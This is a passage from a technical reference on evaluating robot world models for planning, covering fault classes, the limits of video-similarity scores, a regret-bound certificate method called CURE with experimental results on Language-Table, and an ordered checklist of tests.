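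The model that judges whether a generated video shows success also makes errors. Khose and colleagues found that the best of their vision-language models was right about task completion in 74.4 per cent of generated videos, while others tended to report too many successes or too many failures. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) describes how to separate these errors from the video model's by testing the judge on 1,000 simulator videos with known results before using it on generated ones.

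Testing also becomes a search when a developer runs 20 versions of a policy and keeps the one with the best score. Chance alone will make the winner look too good. If all 20 really succeed 60 per cent of the time and each gets 50 trials, the best score will average about 73 per cent. This would happen on a real robot too, but a world model adds errors that favour some versions over others, and running more trials in the same model doesn't remove those errors.

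### Six faults in four uses

The table pairs each of the six fault classes with each of the four uses. Each cell gives the typical harm, whether new camera frames correct it while the robot works or the test runs, and whether the evidence is measured or inferred. "Measured" means researchers tested the fault, or a remedy for it, in that use. "Inferred" means the harm follows from how the use works, or only single examples support it.

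| Fault | Ranking actions | Following a video | Training a policy | Testing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene misread | Chooses a path into a missing or misplaced obstacle; rarely; measured | Follows a plan for a different scene; rarely; inferred | Practises in scenes that don't exist; partly; inferred | Gives wrong scores in unfamiliar scenes; no; inferred |
| Impossible motion | Prefers a push that works only in the model; partly; inferred | Infers actions for changes that no action produces; partly; measured | Rewards false successes; partly; measured, with mixed results | Counts impossible successes; no; inferred |
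| Action not followed | Scores different actions almost alike; rarely; measured | Does little harm unless the video ignores the instruction; partly; inferred | Rewards actions that would fail; partly; measured | Makes weak policies look good; no; overrating measured, cause inferred |
| Drift and forgetting | Misjudges the later steps of a plan; often; measured | Leads the robot to the wrong place late in the task; partly; inferred | Teaches responses to situations that don't occur; partly; inferred | Makes the policy react to false frames; no; measured in one small study |
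| Wrong spread of futures | Chooses a risky action because accidents are missing; only before the accident; measured | Treats one possible future as certain, or follows a blur; partly; measured for blur only | Never practises for rare accidents; rarely; inferred | Reports too few or too many accidents; no; inferred |
| Errors found by search | Chooses an overrated plan; often, unless the damage is permanent; measured | Selects a video because of an impossible shortcut; partly; inferred | Learns tricks that work only in the model; rarely; measured | Selects an overrated policy; no; inferred |

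The mug is an example of the third row. A gentle push moves it 10 centimetres, a normal push 14 and a hard push 18, but the model predicts 13.6, 14 and 14.4, which vary too little with the force of the push. The mug has to stop within 1 centimetre of a mark 14 centimetres away.

A planner that ranks the three pushes compares predicted misses of 0.4, 0 and 0.4 centimetres. If rollouts were perfectly repeatable, it would choose the normal push and succeed. If repeated rollouts vary by 2 centimetres, the choice is close to random, and a wrong choice leaves the mug 4 centimetres off. The next camera frame shows the miss, but the planner has to use the same model to choose a correcting push.

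The fault may not affect a robot that follows a video. The video generator is told to push the mug to the mark but is not given a speed, so the error of ignoring the speed cannot occur. If the video shows the usual slide of 14 centimetres, the inverse dynamics model can correctly infer a normal push.

In training, all three pushes bring the imagined mug within 1 centimetre of the mark and earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't favour the normal push, and if the policy learns to push hard, the real mug stops 4 centimetres too far. A policy that always pushes hard would succeed every time in a test inside the model without random variation, but would always fail on the real table.

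## Judging when a prediction can be trusted

Developers usually judge a world model by a score for how closely its generated video resembles real video, because computing the score takes only the model's output and some recordings. But planning requires the model to rank candidate actions correctly, and a model can be good at generating realistic video and bad at ranking actions, or the reverse.

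### What the video scores measure

The most common scores are PSNR, LPIPS and FVD. PSNR measures pixel error, so it can be higher for the model that is worse for planning. If a mug covers 1 per cent of the frame and a model puts it in entirely the wrong place, about 2 per cent of the pixels are wrong, half where the mug should be and half where the model put it. If each is off by half the full range, the mean squared error is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, and the PSNR is 23 decibels. Another model puts the mug in the right place but makes the whole frame a tenth of the range too bright. Its mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 and its PSNR is only 20 decibels, although it is better for planning a push.

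LPIPS passes the predicted and actual frames through an image-recognition network and compares its internal features, with weights chosen to match people's judgements of similarity. It is less sensitive than PSNR to small shifts and changes in brightness. But it also averages over the picture, so a small object in the wrong place may have little effect on the score.

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares a whole set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A network turns every video into a list of features. If m and C are the mean and covariance of these features, with r for real and g for generated videos, then

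FVD = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. Because FVD never checks which video belongs to which action, a model could generate perfect videos of 300 pushes, assign them to the wrong pushes and still get a perfect score. A planner using that model would choose almost at random.

Developers usually compute all three scores on recorded actions, so an action that rarely appears in the recordings hardly affects the scores. PSNR and LPIPS also penalize a model for showing a possible future other than the recorded one.

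Better predictions don't always improve planning. In the World-in-World tests, visual quality was a poor predictor of success. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compares model designs that differ in prediction quality. The designs gave statistically equivalent planning results in 11 of 12 combinations of horizon and number of candidates. In the twelfth, the search was so small that every design did poorly.

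### Claims and evidence in published work

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers measure when they present a world model. It finds that papers often support claims about decision-making with evidence about the images a model generates. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning had already described this problem as objective mismatch, meaning that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step is often a poor guide to how well an agent performs when using it.

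The survey sorts evidence into eight levels.

| Level | What researchers test | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Whether the video looks realistic | FVD, human preference |
| L1 | Whether it matches a recorded future | PSNR, LPIPS |
| L2 | Whether it fits the instruction and the scene | Ratings by vision-language models |
| L3 | Whether it looks physically possible | Questions about contact, depth and permanence |
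| L4 | Whether a different action changes the outcome correctly | Errors in the paths of objects and grippers |
| L5 | Whether it predicts success or reward | Accuracy and calibration of predicted success |
| L6 | Whether it ranks fixed policies correctly | Correlation with real success rates |
| L7 | Whether using it improves decisions | Success in planning, improvement of a policy |

Yu and colleagues don't treat the levels as a single scale, because a model can do well at L7 without ever generating pictures, or fail at L6 despite generating excellent video. They suggest L4 as the minimum for a model meant for making decisions, because the lower levels don't test what happens when the action changes.

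They then counted which kinds of evidence were reported in roughly forty works on training, testing or planning with world models, the group most likely to make claims about decisions. The most common measures were similarity to recorded video (L1) and final task success (L7), and many reported only these two. About a dozen tested whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly. Essentially none reported an exploitability gap, the difference between the predicted and real value of plans or policies optimized against the model.

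The counts are approximate because they come from the measures listed in the survey's tables, not from a full audit of every appendix. Measuring the gap between imagined and real performance isn't difficult where a simulator is available. Ha and Schmidhuber did this in 2018 by comparing their agent's survival in the imagined game with its survival in the real one.

An engineer choosing between two complete robot systems may need only their final success rates. Yu and colleagues accept this, but point out that success also depends on the search method, the reward model and the choice of data. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the world model is good, or that it would work with another planner. Yu and colleagues also accept picture scores as a substitute where those scores have been shown to track decisions.

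### A bound on regret

Kim and colleagues propose a way to judge a world model by its decisions, using only the training data and some held-out recordings. They call it CURE, for Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore. It starts from a bound on regret that they take from Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*. For any planner π that chooses from a fixed set of actions,

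Reg(π) ≤ ε · ‖α_π* − α_π‖ + E[û(x, a*) − û_π(x)].

Here û(x, a) is the utility, or score, that the model predicts for action a in scene x, and û_π(x) is its average over the actions the planner might take. The best action is a*, and an ideal planner π* always takes it.

The factor ε measures the model's error. For each scene and action, Kim and colleagues take the difference between real and predicted utility, δ = μ − û. They then subtract the scene's average error, because an error shared by every action doesn't change the ranking. The factor ε is the root mean square of the remainder, δ̄, over the training recordings.

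The other factor measures support, using the ratio α introduced at the start of this reference. The double bars again mean a root mean square over the recordings. The factor is zero if the planner takes the best action everywhere. It is large if the planner and the ideal planner differ on actions that the recordings rarely contain.

The last term is the predicted utility the planner gives up by not taking a*. A planner that always takes the action with the highest predicted utility gives up nothing. Kim and colleagues mainly use a planner that stays closer to the recorded behaviour, which can make the last term positive. It sets π(a|x) proportional to π̂_b(a|x) · exp(û(x, a)/β), where π̂_b is an estimate of how often each action was recorded and a larger β keeps the planner closer to π̂_b.

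The regret is the loss that the model predicts plus the error in that prediction, E[Σ (π* − π) · δ̄], where the sum is over the actions. Multiplying and dividing by the recorded probabilities turns this error into the average of (α_π* − α_π) · δ̄ over the recordings. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the root mean squares of α_π* − α_π and δ̄, which gives the bound.

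In the earlier example, half of the recorded pushes were on the mug's body and 5 in 1,000 were on its handle, which gave ratios of 2 and 200. If the handle push is best and the planner always pushes the body, the support factor is √(0.5 × 2² + 0.005 × 200²), or about 14.2. With a model error of 0.5 centimetres, the first term allows a regret of 7.1 centimetres. If a quarter of the recorded pushes had been on the handle, the term would allow only 1.2 centimetres.

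The allowance has to be this large because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare action is large. A model could be wrong by about 7 centimetres on pushes to the handle and almost perfect on all other pushes, and its root mean square error over the recordings would still be only 0.5 centimetres.

### From the bound to a certificate

Nobody can compute the bound directly, because it depends on the unknown best action. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the planner with every fixed action b in the set:

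Cert_b = E[û_π(x) − û(x, b)] − ε̂ · ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖

The hats mark estimates. The first term is the planner's predicted advantage over always taking b, and the second is how much of that advantage could come from model error and thin support. The model passes if Cert_b is above −τ for every action b, where τ is a tolerance the developer chooses.

If the model predicts that pushing the body beats pushing the handle by 3 centimetres, the certificate for the handle push is 3 − 7.1 = −4.1 centimetres with the original recordings, so the model fails at a tolerance of 1 centimetre. If a quarter of the recordings showed handle pushes, the certificate would be 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 centimetres, and the comparison would pass.

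A pass for the whole model means only that no single action, repeated in every scene, would do better by more than τ, so a planner could pass and still choose badly in many scenes. Kim and colleagues also compute the certificate for one scene at a time, and a pass then limits the regret of that decision to τ. This version checks only actions with enough support in the recordings, so it could miss a much better push that rarely appears there.

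The guarantee holds with high probability under several assumptions. The recordings have to be independent samples of the kind of scene the planner will face. No hidden factor can affect both the recorded action and its outcome. For example, if an operator pushed hard only when a mug felt full, and the camera couldn't show its contents, a model would learn that hard pushes move mugs a short way. The estimates also have to be good. Kim and colleagues obtain ε̂ by training a regression to predict the model's error on held-out recordings, and this regression has to extrapolate for actions that nobody recorded.

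### Certified decisions and sharp videos

The main tests used Language-Table, a task in which a robot pushes a block towards a target. The world model was a diffusion model with 28 million parameters. Kim and colleagues created high, partial and low support by letting 25, 5 or 0.5 per cent of the recordings depart from a default action. They scaled regret so that the best action in the set scores 0 and a random action averages 1.

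In simulation, 22 per cent of decisions passed the certificate. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The 22 per cent of decisions with the highest PSNR had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. In a task where a simulated arm pushes a block, certified decisions had a regret of 0.07, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

Part of the gap in regret between decisions that passed and those that did not comes from differences in support, or how well each of the three training sets covered the actions. Only 4 per cent of decisions passed at low support, compared with 25 per cent at partial and 37 per cent at high. Average regret was about 0.72 at low support, between 0.14 and 0.25 at partial, and near zero at high. Picking decisions at random within each level, in the same proportions as those that passed, would already give an average regret of roughly 0.10 to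 0.14, against 0.34 to 0.38 for the rest. A developer who knew the level of support could therefore get much of the benefit without the certificate.

The certificate also works within a single trained model, though less strongly. Its rank correlation with regret was −0.67 over all decisions and −0.40 among the decisions of one model. For PSNR, the correlation within one model was close to zero (about −0.03), so the poor result for high-PSNR decisions must come mainly from differences between models.

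FVD was misleading in the same way. On held-out recordings, the standard model had an FVD of 22 and the model chosen by CURE had 80, so the standard model's videos were much more realistic, but its regret was 3.1 times as high as the CURE model's.

### New data, reweighting or more computation

CURE uses the certificate to choose a remedy. It first tests three versions of the world model that share a design and recordings but differ in training. If none passes and the planner's apparent advantage rests on poorly supported actions, the robot records new examples. Otherwise, CURE keeps the version that passes by the widest margin. It then looks in each scene for actions whose predicted utility is within 2ε̂ of the best, too close for the model to separate. If these have enough support, it doubles the number of rollouts and candidates until one action stands out or the computing budget runs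 out.

For the new recordings, CURE calculates how many examples of each action are missing:

d(x, b) = n · max(0, 1/(|B|M) − π̂_b(b|x)),

where n is the number of recordings, |B| the number of possible actions and M the largest weight that CURE accepts. With 10,000 recordings, 20 possible pushes and M = 10, each push should make up at least 0.5 per cent of the recordings. One that makes up 0.1 per cent is 40 recordings short.

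At low support on simulated Language-Table, 300 new recordings chosen by CURE cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number of extra recordings of the original behaviour cut it to 0.38, and recordings of whichever action the model ranked best cut it to 0.34. Spreading the recordings evenly over all actions did nearly as well as CURE, at 0.31, because almost every action lacked data. Targeting helped more when the budget had to cover all three support levels. CURE then reached a regret of 0.13 with 600 recordings, while an even split between the levels needed 900 to reach the same regret.

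Reweighting uses the existing recordings but makes rare actions count more in training. Each action's weight is its probability under a uniform choice, ν, divided by its probability in the recordings. Dividing by a tiny estimated probability would be unstable, so the method trains a network α to minimize E[α(X, A)² − 2 Σ_a ν(a) α(X, a)], which is lowest when α equals this ratio. A preliminary outcome model fills in the training loss for actions the recordings lack, and the weighted recordings correct its mistakes. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the outcome model, so moderate errors in both do limited harm. A variant called retargeting gives more weight to the actions the planner chooses.

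At partial support, reweighting lowered regret on simulated Language-Table from 0.25 to 0.17, and retargeting lowered it to 0.14. At low support, regret was between 0.72 and 0.73 with or without either change. Reweighting lowered regret at low support in other tasks, by 0.23 when a simulated ball was kicked through a gust of wind and by 0.13 on real Language-Table video. It raised regret in the arm's pushing task at partial and high support, so CURE kept the standard model there.

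More computation helped only where the data covered the actions. At partial support, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut the retargeted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. At low support, the same increase changed the standard model's regret from 0.75 to 0.77. Raising the number of rollouts per action from 1 to 16 lowered the retargeted model's regret from 0.17 to 0.12 at partial support, but left it above 0.68 at low support. Averaging reduces random variation between rollouts but doesn't correct an error they share.

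### Pessimistic rules and ensembles

A common alternative is to score each action pessimistically, so that an action with an uncertain prediction is chosen only if its predicted outcome is better by a larger margin. Kim and colleagues tested four such rules. One subtracts a penalty for actions with few recordings. Another subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation between rollouts, and a third uses the worst rollout. The fourth uses a lower bound based on the disagreement among ten trained world models.

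The table gives average regret over four tasks. At low support, the pessimistic rules also had the 300 new recordings that CURE had collected.

| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Reweighting only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| More rollouts only | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| New recordings only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
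| Penalty for few recordings | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.152 |
| Penalty for varied rollouts | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Worst rollout | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.146 |
| Ten-model lower bound | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

The three single-model pessimistic rules did worse than ordinary scoring at every support level when the low-support comparison included the new recordings. The ordinary planner already favours recorded actions, so a further penalty may have made the choices too cautious. These averages don't show whether pessimism would help where a rare accident is far worse than a missed target.

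The ten-model rule came closest to CURE, whose regret was 10 to 25 per cent lower. However, CURE used 16 rollouts per action, while the pessimistic rules used 4. With 4 rollouts, CURE's regret was 0.385, 0.192 and 0.121, which is 10, 19 and 5 per cent lower than the ten-model rule's. The difference at high support is small enough that the confidence intervals overlap. A developer could combine the two approaches, since pessimistic rules change how the planner scores predictions and CURE mostly changes the model and its data.

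Reweighting every model barely changed average regret at partial support and raised it at high support. Removing reweighting from CURE raised regret at partial support from 0.178 to 0.240. The benefit of reweighting therefore depends on using the checks to decide when to apply it.

### One choice from a fixed list

Kim and colleagues used a small model for the main experiments, partly because they repeated the experiments with 20 random seeds. They report that regret also fell with models of up to 340 million parameters, with the DIAMOND world model and with CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained video generator. On CogVideoX-2B, certified decisions had a regret of 0.016, compared with 0.245 for the rest. The largest current generators are many times larger than CogVideoX-2B.

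The planner in these tests makes one choice from a fixed list, and the model generates a short clip of the result. A robot that clears a table makes many choices in a row, and their support ratios multiply. If each of five movements is four times as likely under the planner as in the recordings, the ratio for the whole sequence is 4⁵, or 1,024. The cross-entropy method creates new action sequences as it searches, so there is no fixed list to compare. Kim and colleagues don't test the certificate in either situation.

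The real-video results are weaker evidence than the simulated ones because a separate model had to estimate the outcomes of pushes the robot had not made. An error in that model could make a bad choice look good.

### Why warning signals disagree between tests

Hansen and Wang found that signals inside a world model closely track its errors, but Tian and colleagues found that novelty scores barely separate good plans from bad ones. Both results can be true because the first test used recorded actions and the second used actions chosen by a planner.

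A warning signal can catch most of a model's bad predictions and still miss the ones that mislead a planner. Suppose a model predicts the results of 1,000 ordinary pushes of a mug, 900 well and 100 badly, and the signal flags 90 of the bad predictions. A planner trying to move the mug onto a mark keeps only the rollouts that show it there. Of the well-predicted pushes, 20 really do put it on the mark. If the flagged predictions show blurred or missing mugs, the planner would reject them even without the signal. If the 10 unflagged errors all show the mug on the mark, 10 of the 30 remaining plans are false successes, and the signal has flagged none of them.

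The results on optimized plans fit this explanation. On 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, Tian and colleagues could compare an earlier plan that worked with a later one that failed. In every case, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan. On Cube, 95 per cent of the failing plans ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real frame would be.

The two studies also differed in their tasks and signals. Hansen and Wang's sequences came from 200 tasks, so a signal could do well partly by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, while Tian and colleagues compared plans within one task. Two of Hansen and Wang's signals rely on the model generating its prediction from noise, which the latent models in the other study don't do. Neither study shows how Hansen and Wang's signals would perform on optimized plans.

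The methods that helped with optimized plans used information from outside the prediction. The round-trip check uses the planned actions, an ensemble uses separately trained models, and the certificate uses the training data.

The two findings on data collection conflict less than they seem to, because both studies found that choosing recordings by the model's uncertainty helps. In Hansen and Wang's experiments, recordings from states where the model was uncertain led to better planning than random recordings did, but they didn't compare uncertainty with a rule based on support. In Kim and colleagues' test, choosing 300 recordings by uncertainty cut regret from 0.73 to 0.38, while choosing them by missing support cut it to about 0.3.

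Their model also faced entirely new tasks, where large errors were common and easy to detect. Kim and colleagues' model knew the scenes but had seen few of the possible actions. Such a model can confidently predict that pushing the handle will work like pushing the body, so a search for uncertain predictions would miss the handle. It can also be uncertain only because the outcome is random. *Learning from World Feedback* describes another cause of misleading uncertainty. The model couldn't observe a damping coefficient, and the motion also followed different rules beyond a certain angle.

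Counting how often each action appears in the data is practical when there are only 20 possible pushes. Hansen and Wang's robots chose up to 16 numbers at every step and planned 32 steps ahead, so almost no sequence of actions would occur twice. For robots like these, the model's uncertainty may still be the more practical guide.

### An order of checks

An engineer can test a particular model and planner in the following order. The early checks take less work, and a failure in one makes the later results hard to interpret.

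1. Write down the decision that the model is for, including the possible actions, the horizon and the measure of success. In Shang and colleagues' tests, video quality tracked people's ratings more closely than success in planning.
2. Compare camera frames from the robot's workplace with the model's reconstructions of them. On new tasks, Hansen and Wang's model got scenes wrong before it had predicted any motion.
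3. Keep the first frame, change the action and generate several rollouts of each version. Include actions that should fail. What-If World and MiraBench exposed faults of both kinds in most of the models they tested.
4. Count how often the recordings contain the actions that the planner chooses, and record new examples where they are missing. At low support on simulated Language-Table, neither reweighting nor extra computation could replace the missing recordings.
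5. Run the planner with its full search budget on about 50 problems, and compare the predicted and real results of its plan after each round. On Wall, this test revealed that a longer search made the plans worse. With 30 rounds, it takes 1,500 trials, so on a real robot it may be practical to test only an early plan and the final one.
6. Measure the success of the first plan separately from success with replanning, over the full length of the task. On Wall, replanning solved many problems that the first plan had failed to solve, but it can't rescue a mug that has fallen off the table.
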